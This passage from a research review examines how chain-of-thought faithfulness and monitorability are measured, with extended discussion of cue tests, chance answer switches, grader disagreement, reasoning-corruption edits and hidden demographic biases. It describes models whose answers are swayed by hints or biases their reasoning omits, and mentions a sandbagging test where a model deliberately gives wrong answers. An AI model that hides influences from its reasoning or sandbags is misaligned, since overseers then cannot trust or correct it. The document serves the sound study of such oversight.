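Chua and Evans's data suggest that this happens. Only 63% of the DeepSeek-R1 responses that credited the professor came from questions where the answer had switched. For Gemini's reasoning model, the figure was 24%. The judge was told to reject responses that didn't choose the professor's answer, so most of the remaining claims probably came from the quarter of questions where the model had already chosen that answer without the cue. If all of them did, R1 credited the professor on about 20% of those questions and Gemini on about half. Some of these claims may be true, since a cue can make a model more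 confident in an answer without changing it.

If chance switches mention the cue 20% of the time, the true rate in the 1,000-question example is about 67% instead of 71%. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, derive limits that hold whatever this percentage is. With *R* = 1 − *b*/*s*, the share of switches that the cue must account for, they are

$$\max\left(0, \frac{V_{\text{observed}} + R - 1}{R}\right) \le V_{\text{true}} \le \min\left(1, \frac{V_{\text{observed}}}{R}\right)$$

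The earlier correction gives the upper limit, since it assumes that no response that switched by chance mentions the cue. The lower limit assumes that as many of these responses as possible mention it. In the example, the true rate lies between 51% and 71%. If a third of background changes are to the cued answer, the limits are 58% and 61% for R1 with the professor cue, and 0% and 7% for V3.

The upper limit matches a score that *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI) introduced to measure how well a monitor can detect influences by reading a model's reasoning. Fu and colleagues show that using this limit alone can make training look more successful than it was. After they trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B to describe cues in its reasoning, its score on one set of logic problems rose by 12 points using the upper limit but fell by 6 points using the lower one.

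### Cues that chance rarely reaches

A test whose cue points to the right answer is especially vulnerable to chance, because a model that got a question wrong once may get it right on the next attempt. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) took mathematics problems that two small models had just got wrong and gave them to the models again with a hint to the correct answer. They kept the responses that switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When they ran the same problems again without the hint, the models solved 59% of them in a single new attempt. The models got only 25% to 29% of the problems wrong twice in a row.

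Well over half of these apparent cases of hidden influence may therefore be due to chance. The share is this high partly because Angdembay and colleagues had already removed every response that mentioned the hint, and responses that switch answers by chance tend not to mention it. The researchers describe their label as a difference between two sampled answers and do not claim that the models needed the hint.

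A model is less likely to switch to the cued answer by chance if that answer is wrong, and even less likely if the question is open-ended. *CRoS (2026)* includes an open-ended question about the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The right answer is 0.234, and the cue gives 0.24609375. A model is very unlikely to give that number by chance, so almost every switch to it must come from the cue.

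If a cue points to a strange wrong answer, a monitor could detect the cue's influence from the answer alone, without using the reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) therefore uses correct answers as hints. But it compares only one response with the hint to one without it. Greedy decoding removes much of the sampling noise, but the hint still changes the wording of the prompt, and a model that was close to the right answer may switch to it because of the new wording. A strange wrong answer is the better choice for tests that measure only whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

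### Repeating both versions of the question

Researchers can also measure the background rate for each question by running it many times with and without the cue. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) run each version 30 times. They estimate the cue's effect as the difference in how often the two versions produce the cued answer.

Guan and colleagues at first kept every question with a positive difference. But when a cue has no effect, the difference will still be positive by chance on nearly half of the questions. Requiring a large difference removes many of these questions but keeps those where chance exaggerated the effect most. The researchers therefore now split the runs at random, using 60% to decide whether to keep a question and the other 40% to calculate its score, so that a chance result in the first set does not inflate the score.

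The new filter changed how Guan and colleagues interpreted a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Late in one training run, the score had fallen, which made the model's reasoning look harder to monitor. With the filter, fewer than 10% of the questions still showed a reliable effect from about step 600 onward, too few to report a score. Many of the wrong answers then were not the ones the prompt had suggested. The researchers conclude that the fall came from noise, not from the model hiding its intentions.

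The stricter filter also discards real effects. With 18 runs of each version in the first set, a cue that raised the cued answer's share from 30% to 60% would pass the filter only about half the time. The filter may also keep different questions for different models, which makes their scores harder to compare.

The problem is worse with fewer runs. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, run each version four times and keep questions where the cued answer appears more often with the cue than without it. If a model gives the cued answer to a question half the time regardless of the cue, the question would still have a 36% chance of passing. Correcting each question separately then magnifies chance differences. Suppose the cued answer appears in three of four runs with the cue and two of four without it. The cue appears to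 account for only a third of the three answers, so the question gets full marks if one of the three responses mentions the cue and zero if none does.

### How a hint changes the reasoning

Repeated runs can show that a hint made an answer more common, but not where in the reasoning the hint had its effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this using a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran each exam question 100 times with a professor's hint to a wrong answer and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the wrong answer's share by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

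They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that chain, and let it finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences, with no single sentence responsible for most of the rise.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait", which often marks a reversal in these models' reasoning, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

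The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this account than it looks, because any chain that ends in answer B will tend to make B more likely as the model receives more of it, even if the original prompt had no hint. Comparing these chains with unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer would isolate the hint's contribution. A few of the 40 questions may also have passed the 10-point threshold by chance. If the true share was 30% with and without the hint, about 6% of questions would still show a difference that large. The drop in "Wait" does not depend on choosing chains that ended in a particular answer, so it is better evidence that the hint changes how the model reasons.

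If the hint does work through many small nudges, there may be no clear answer to whether it caused a particular response. A hint that raises an answer's share from 30% to 60% accounts for half of the responses that give that answer, but the test can't show which half. It is also harder to say where in its reasoning the model should have acknowledged the hint. Failing to acknowledge it still matters, because a reader would need to know about the hint to predict how the model would answer without it.

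### One acknowledgement in many attempts

A chain of thought may leave out a cue because it is only a partial summary of what influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tests this explanation by drawing 128 responses to each question with a cue. It keeps those that give the cued answer and estimates the probability that at least one of *k* such responses mentions the cue. If *n* responses give the cued answer and *c* of them mention the cue, the estimate for that question is

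$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance that all *k* responses are silent.

With the professor cue, the average approached 0.9 at 16 responses for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. When the cue was a label in the question's metadata or a black square beside an option, drawing more responses barely raised the average for any of the three models. The paper interprets the steep rise for the professor cue as a sign that many responses that omit the cue are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a model that never reported the cue would not start to do so with more attempts.

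A high figure for 16 attempts is compatible with a low one for each. If every response has the same 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

and the other 87% of responses are still silent. A chance of about 4% per response is enough to reach 0.5. Errors by the judge also accumulate. If it wrongly found a mention in 1% of silent responses, 16 attempts would produce at least one false mention 15% of the time. The judge in this experiment agreed with the researchers' own labels in 80% of cases, although the nearly flat results for the other two cues suggest that false mentions were not common everywhere.

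The experiment shows that Gemma sometimes reports the professor's influence. It doesn't show that the responses that omit it are faithful, because each comes from a separate run that may have reached the same answer in a different way. Whether to call those responses incomplete or unfaithful depends partly on the purpose. The best of 16 responses is informative for studying what a model can report, but a doctor or safety monitor who reads only one response needs to know how often a single response reports the influence.

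### The grader as a source of instability

The verbalisation rate for the same responses depends on which grader judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of cue. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compared graders on the 10,276 responses in which models had switched to the cued answer under five of the six cues.

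One grader counted a response as faithful if its reasoning contained a phrase such as "the professor suggested", and three language models voted on the remaining responses. The other grader, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the answer depended on the cue.

| Cue | Phrase search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Accepted only by search and vote | Accepted only by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
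| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| What the automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

For the sycophancy cue, the two graders disagreed on 885 of 2,034 responses, and all but two of the disagreements went the same way. The phrase search alone accepted 96.8% of the responses, so very few reached the three voting models, which also checked for dependence. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference between mentioning an expert and relying on one. A response such as "the professor suggested B, but I will work it out myself" mentions an expert without relying on one.

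Two methods can produce similar overall rates and still disagree about individual responses. For the cue about the automated grader, the two methods differed by only 3 points in their overall rates but disagreed on 543 of 2,829 responses.

The choice of grader also changed the models' faithfulness rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under search and vote, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Chua and Evans found that changing their judge's prompt moved the rates of all models by similar amounts, so rankings may be more stable when every version of the judge applies the same criterion. Wang and colleagues likewise found that three judge models using one criterion all agreed over 90% of the time on a set of logic problems.

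*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, counts any explicit reference to a hint as acknowledgement and reports that its phrase search agreed perfectly with human spot checks. This agreement is evidence that the search detects references to the hint, but not that it detects whether the model admits relying on the hint. It also doesn't settle which of the two should count as acknowledgement.

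For strong cues, the choice of grader affects the measured rate far more than chance switching does. In Young's tests, the sycophancy cue changed 34% of answers to the cued option. If 5% of answers would have changed anyway and a third of those landed on that option, chance would account for about 5% of the switches. Correcting for this would raise Sonnet's acknowledgment rate from 53.9% to about 57%, while changing the grader raises it to 97.3%. Applying the same correction to the 97.3% gives an impossible 102%, so at that background rate some chance switches must have mentioned the professor. This is expected when a passing reference counts as acknowledgment.

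Chance matters more for the weakest cue in Young's tests, which moved the target answer to the first position. It produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or 3.1%, which is within the range of background changes that Chua and Evans measured. Young left it out of the comparison between graders because it adds no text that could be mentioned in the reasoning. Young also ran each question just once without a cue and used that answer as the baseline for all six cues, which pointed to the same wrong option. If a model usually chose that option but happened to choose another in the baseline run, all six cues could appear to have changed its answer.

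The verbalisation rate also depends on which text the grader reads. Using keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This may affect the comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and V3, because R1 reasons in a separate trace before it replies, while V3 reasons in the reply. Part of the gap between 59% and 7% could arise because models mention the cue less often in text meant for users, and correcting for chance switches would not remove that part.

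## Faithfulness tests that edit inputs or reasoning

Cue tests add an artificial hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Other faithfulness tests insert an ordinary word into the question, damage the reasoning, or look for biases that affect decisions without appearing in the reasoning. General instability distorts these tests too, and in some of them a model whose answers change easily looks more faithful than a stable one.

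### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained small models to answer questions and explain each answer in a sentence. They then inserted a word or short phrase into the question. If the answer changed and the explanation contained none of the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit and has to say how this relates to the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answers "neutral" (neither proved nor contradicted). Adding "blue" before "suit" changes its answer to "contradiction", which makes sense because the man's suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the color.

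Atanasova and colleagues mainly used a second model to find words that would change the answer. For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives and adverbs, trying four words in each of four places. At least one of these 16 attempts changed the answer on 34% to 52% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. In 54% to 84% of those cases, the explanation did not mention the word.

With 16 attempts, even a slightly unstable model will often change its answer. If each insertion had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, at least one would change it on 39% of questions (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>). Atanasova and colleagues point out that more attempts could expose more unfaithful explanations, and they do not present their figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. But instability also affects comparisons between models. If two models write equally candid explanations, the one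 whose answers change more easily will have more of its explanations counted as unfaithful.

### Whether a random word is a cause or noise

Atanasova and colleagues think an explanation should mention a randomly inserted word that changes the answer, even if the word acted indirectly, for example by making the model focus on a different part of the sentence. They expect such indirect effects to be rare but did not test this. When the output is repeatable, their position has a strong basis, because the inserted word is the only difference between the two prompts. A reader who doesn't know that the word mattered will wrongly predict the model's answer to the original question.

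On the other reading, the word is noise. Suppose a model is almost evenly split between two answers, and any of ten unrelated adjectives would have tipped it the same way. An explanation that credited "joyous" would wrongly imply that "sleepy" would have led to a different answer. It would be more accurate to say that the model was nearly undecided.

Inserting several different words in the same place would show whether the model is responding to a word's meaning or is unstable on that question. If "blue" changes the answer but "black" and "expensive" do not, the model is responding to the colour, and the explanation should mention it. If most adjectives change the answer, the model is unstable. Without this check, an explanation that omits the inserted word doesn't show that the model relied on the word's meaning and hid it.

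### Probability shifts instead of flips

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, identify two other problems with the word-insertion test. An explanation that repeats the whole question always passes, because it contains every inserted word. Like the flip rate, the test also counts a shift in probability from 49% to 51% but not one from 1% to 49%.

They therefore measure how far each insertion moves the model's answer probabilities, using the total variation distance:

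$$TVD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

*P(x)* and *Q(x)* are the probabilities of answer *x* before and after the insertion. With only two possible answers, the distance is the change in the probability of either one. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. It is positive if explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

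Suppose a researcher inserts one word into each of four yes-or-no questions.

| Probability of "yes" before and after | Distance | Does the answer flip? | Is the word in the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 | Yes | No |
| 0.01 to 0.49 | 0.48 | No | Yes |
| 0.80 to 0.78 | 0.02 | No | No |
| 0.90 to 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |

The original test covers only the two flips, and one of the two explanations counts as unfaithful, a rate of 50%. The correlation is 0.99 because the explanations mention exactly the two words that mattered most. If the explanations repeated every question in full, the original test's unfaithfulness rate would be zero, and the correlation would be undefined because the mentions would never vary.

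The two measures can disagree just as sharply on real data. Siegel and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models on three datasets. When the 70-billion-parameter model explained its answers after giving them, its rate of unfaithful explanations was lower on common-sense questions (24%) than on logical inferences (29%). But the correlation was also lower on the common-sense questions (0.08) than on the inferences (0.41). The common-sense explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned unimportant words almost as often as important ones.

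The correlation also has a natural reference point of zero, its value when mentions are unrelated to influence, whereas the original test has no obvious score for a random explanation. Close calls are less of a problem too, because a tiny shift that happens to flip the answer now counts for little. But the correlation still doesn't distinguish large shifts caused by the word's meaning from those caused by the disturbance of adding a word. If half of the variance in the distances comes from disturbance, and the explanations mention words only according to their meaning, the correlation can't exceed 0.71 (the square root of 0.5), however faithful the explanations are. Comparing each insertion with a matched paraphrase would show how much of the variance comes from disturbance.

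### Damaging the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short, replaced it with filler, inserted a mistake or paraphrased it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same after any of the first three edits, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. After a paraphrase, a changed answer counts as evidence of unfaithfulness, because an answer that depends on what the reasoning means should stay the same.

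Instability therefore has opposite effects in different tests:

| Test | Result that counts as unfaithful | How an unstable model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a word into the question | The answer changes and the explanation omits the word | Less faithful |
| Cut, replace or corrupt the reasoning | The answer stays the same | More faithful |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | The answer changes | Less faithful |
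| Leave out the reasoning altogether | The answer stays the same | More faithful |

The last row is a measure that takes less compute, which Lanham and colleagues used to compare models of different sizes. They asked each question with and without a chain of thought and calculated how often the two answers matched. They took a high match rate as a sign of unfaithfulness, because it meant that the model rarely needed its reasoning. Within one family of Anthropic models, the rate fell as the models grew to 13 billion parameters and then rose up to 175 billion, so medium-sized models seemed to be the most faithful.

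Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suspected that the left side of the V had a simpler cause. A small model that can't do the task may just keep choosing the same letter. If it answers "A" to everything, its answers with and without reasoning will always match, and it will look completely unfaithful. To correct for this, they divided the matching rate *S* by a second rate *N*:

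$$U = \frac{S}{N}$$

*N* is how often the model, answering without reasoning, chooses the same letter after the answer options are shuffled. Both versions of the measure were applied to three families of open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

The Pythia models (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) showed a V-shaped curve before the correction and a much flatter one afterwards. For Llama 2, the rate rose with model size before and after. The correction therefore explains the high scores of small models that favour a letter, but not the rise among larger ones.

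The correction also tied the measure to accuracy, which accounted for 2.5% of the variance in scores across models and benchmarks before and 74% afterwards. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the rate at which answers change when a model reasons is a poor measure of faithfulness, since greater accuracy shouldn't by itself make a model's explanations less faithful.

### What the shuffled options measured

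Some of that link to accuracy follows from the shuffling itself. With four options, the right answer keeps the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so a model that answers correctly before and after the shuffle will usually change its letter.

Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions, says "A" to all the others, and gives the same answer with and without reasoning every time. Its matching rate is always 100%, but the corrected score depends on how much it knows:

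| Questions whose answer the model knows | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 100% | 62.5% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 100% | 32.5% | 3.1 |

The model relies equally little on its reasoning in all three rows, but its unfaithfulness score triples as its accuracy rises. Comparing the content of the chosen option instead of its letter would create the opposite problem. A model that always picks "A" would then repeat its choice only a quarter of the time and score 4, while a model that always answers correctly would score 1.

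A baseline for this measure should be an edit that leaves the expected answer unchanged for both weak and strong models. Rewording the question or asking it again without reasoning meets that condition, but shuffling the options does not. Researchers also need to repeat the run with reasoning, because sampling noise alone can change the answer. Bentham and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8. If two runs with reasoning disagree on 15% of questions, and runs with and without reasoning disagree on 20%, much of the apparent reliance on reasoning could be due to chance.

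The measure's other weakness, which no baseline fixes, is that a model can accurately explain an answer it already knew. Bentham and colleagues suggest that larger models may have learned the facts in their reasoning well enough to answer without writing those facts down.

### Evaluating the metrics

Testing such metrics requires explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created them by changing the information a model relies on. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they gave one copy of a model the false claim that she is a researcher and a second copy the false claim that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A metric succeeds when it scores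 the faithful explanation higher.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the share of successes for six of the tests, for which they used 0.50 as the chance level. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the question that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation.

| Metric | Lowest of eight results | Highest of eight results |
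|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Inserting mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, applied to reasoning | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Inserting random words in the question | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the metrics beat chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, with five of its eight results significantly above 0.50, but its best result was only 0.61. Replacing the reasoning with filler worked well for Qwen on fact-checking but favoured the wrong explanation 72% of the time for Gemma on the same task. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that cutting the reasoning short also disrupts the models because half-finished text is unusual input, which is another form of the noise problem.

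The zeros for word insertion look worse than they are because this metric scores each explanation 0 or 1 and counts a tie as a failure. Two random scores would tie half the time, so the faithful explanation would win only 25% of comparisons by chance, not 50%. Ties also explain part of the large gains Zaman and Srivastava found when they replaced yes-or-no scores with changes in probability. For inserted mistakes on fact-checking, the success rate rose from 0.07 to 0.49, which is only about chance.

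The edits did not always change the models' beliefs either. In an analogy task about capital cities, the models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the unfaithful one more than half the time. CC-SHAP's 0.94 comes from that task, so it is weak evidence that the metric works.

### Reliance on reasoning across languages

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of edit to compare eight languages. They asked four open models the same multiple-choice questions in each language and measured how much damaging the reasoning lowered the probability of the original answer. On questions that test knowledge, replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite noticeably lowered that probability for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. They suggest that models rely on their reasoning more often in languages where they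 can't recall the answer.

An obvious alternative explanation is that the models were less stable in Yoruba, where any change to the text may have had a larger effect. They answered only 31% of the Yoruba questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, and they were less sure of their answers.

Two of the study's results are partial evidence against this. First, general instability should affect reasoning questions as well as knowledge questions. On knowledge questions that a model could process in both languages, the one-word mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba in 80 cases and only in English in 9. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40. Yoruba answers were less stable on both kinds of question, but the gap was much larger for knowledge. Second, if the effect came mainly from questions where the model was close to choosing another answer, less confident answers should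 be more sensitive to the mistake than confident ones. Within each language, they were not.

A more direct check would replace one word with a synonym instead of its opposite. Resck and colleagues did paraphrase the reasoning, but their paraphrases can't serve as a matched baseline. They rewrote three-quarters of the text and let the model finish the rest, which changed 16% of answers, compared with 8% for the one-word mistakes. Because the paraphrases altered so much, the researchers treated them as another way of corrupting the reasoning, and so took the additional changes in lower-resource languages as evidence of more faithful reasoning. Under Lanham's interpretation, the same changes would be evidence of less faithful reasoning.

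A model's internal activations do not yet provide a more reliable standard for judging faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used them to estimate a cue's influence, then compared that estimate with whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The correlation was 0.006, but with only 30 reasoning traces, the 95% interval runs from about -0.36 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

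### Biases that the reasoning omits

Most faithfulness tests begin with an influence the researcher has chosen. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender, religion or a formal writing style. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A third model discards an attribute if the two versions also differ in other important ways. This step removed 42% of the candidate attributes. The tested model then decides on both versions and gives its reasoning each time.

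An attribute counts as a hidden bias if it meets two conditions. First, decisions must flip significantly more often in one direction than in the other under McNemar's test. The significance threshold was between 0.03% and 0.16% after correction for the dozens of attributes tested on each model. Second, the reasoning must cite the attribute as a factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. Even a statement that gender is "not a factor" counts as citing it.

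The pipeline found 52 hidden biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6 points more often when the application said the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. In one pair, it called a janitor's stated income of $156,564 suspicious when he was Caucasian and a "strong income level" when he was African American.

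### Chance flips and the 30% threshold

Between 5% and 20% of decisions flipped, a much larger share than the net effects. Testing the direction of the flips keeps random changes from looking like a bias, but the verbalisation rate still includes those changes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted women 4.3 percentage points more often than men across 1,290 pairs of university applications (p = 0.00012). These figures imply that roughly 208 decisions flipped, about 132 in favour of women and 76 in favour of men. If gender only ever helped women, it might have caused only the 56 extra flips in their favour, and chance the other 152. The models answered each version once at a temperature of 0.7, which should produce many chance flips.

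The reasoning cited gender in 10.9% of the flipped pairs, or about 23. If all 23 were among the 56 pairs that flipped because of gender, the true verbalisation rate would be 41%. A model that cited gender in all 56 of those pairs and in no others would have a measured rate of only 27%. Because this is below the 30% threshold, the pipeline would report a hidden bias even though the model's reasoning cited gender in every pair where gender caused the flip.

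Chance flips matter less for the clearest findings. In the test for ethnicity bias in Claude's loan decisions, about 150 pairs flipped, at least 89 of them because of ethnicity by the same calculation. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped pairs, and correcting for chance raises this to at most 3%. Running each version several times would show which other results are as secure.

### New seeds and different signals

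Since a language model writes the application pairs, another set of pairs might give a different result. Arcuschin and colleagues checked this by generating new pairs with three random seeds for nine attributes in the hiring task. They tested Gemma 3 12B at a temperature of zero. The estimated effects had an average standard deviation of 0.64 points across seeds, and none changed sign.

That is small compared with a 5-point effect, but the nine effects averaged only about 1.9 points. One gender effect was 2.0 points with two of the seeds and 0.2 with the third. The five attributes the pipeline had not reported as hidden biases, such as willingness to relocate, had slightly larger effects on average than the four it had reported (2.0 points against 1.6). The check shows that the estimates are fairly repeatable, but not that the pipeline's verdicts separate large effects from small ones.

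The verdicts also depended on how the application indicated gender. Some versions changed the pronouns, others changed a first name such as "Neil" to "Neila", and others added a label such as "male Director". The hiring results include six gender tests. For Claude Sonnet 4, four found a hidden bias towards women of 2.8 to 5.1 points, and the pipeline dropped the other two because the reasoning cited gender too often. For GPT-4.1, three found a hidden bias, one was dropped for the same reason, and two found nothing or were never run. An auditor who used only one way of indicating gender could have concluded that a model had a hidden bias, a bias stated in its reasoning, or no detectable bias.

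The direction of the effect was more consistent than the tests' verdicts. Some tests treated the female version as the one with the attribute, and others the male version. Reversing these roles reversed the sign of the effect, so women were favored either way. This makes it unlikely that the effect arose because the writing model produced better applications whenever it added an attribute.

### Whether these checks replace a paraphrase baseline

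Together, the checks cover much of what a matched paraphrase would. The directional test accounts for random flips, and the new seeds vary the words that express the attribute, which a paraphrase of another sentence would not do. This is good evidence for the claim that a model favours women under a given task prompt.

The checks are less effective for attributes that require extensive rewriting. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 points more often when the application used formal language. But in the published example, the casual applicant wants to "take a nice vacation, just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants a much-needed holiday for the whole family, so the purpose of the loan changed along with the tone. This kind of error might recur with every new seed. A paraphrase that changed as much of the text but kept the tone would show how much rewriting alone changes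 approval rates, and a human reader could check whether the purpose had stayed the same.

Arcuschin and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison in a follow-up on language skills. After finding that QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, they tested four other models with Spanish, French, German and Mandarin. These edits are almost identical in length and form. On Gemma 3 27B, Spanish raised the interview rate by 4.5 points, while French lowered it by 0.5 and Mandarin had no effect. The edit's size can't explain that pattern. But each comparison used only 200 applications, and none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

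The pipeline also uses a single task prompt for each kind of decision, so its estimates include any shift in bias specific to that prompt. Paraphrasing the application would not remove this shift.

Yang and colleagues list faithfulness tests among the methods that need a baseline, but they tested only demographic and style edits. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have applied matched paraphrases to a faithfulness test. The experiment would not be difficult with open models. For tests that insert words into a question, researchers could paraphrase the question, changing as many tokens as the insertion does, and count how often the answer changes. For tests that insert mistakes into the model's reasoning, they could compare each mistake with a synonym substituted at the same position. If synonyms changed answers nearly as often as mistakes did, the test would be measuring how fragile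 the answers are, and its scores would be weak evidence of whether the model follows its reasoning.
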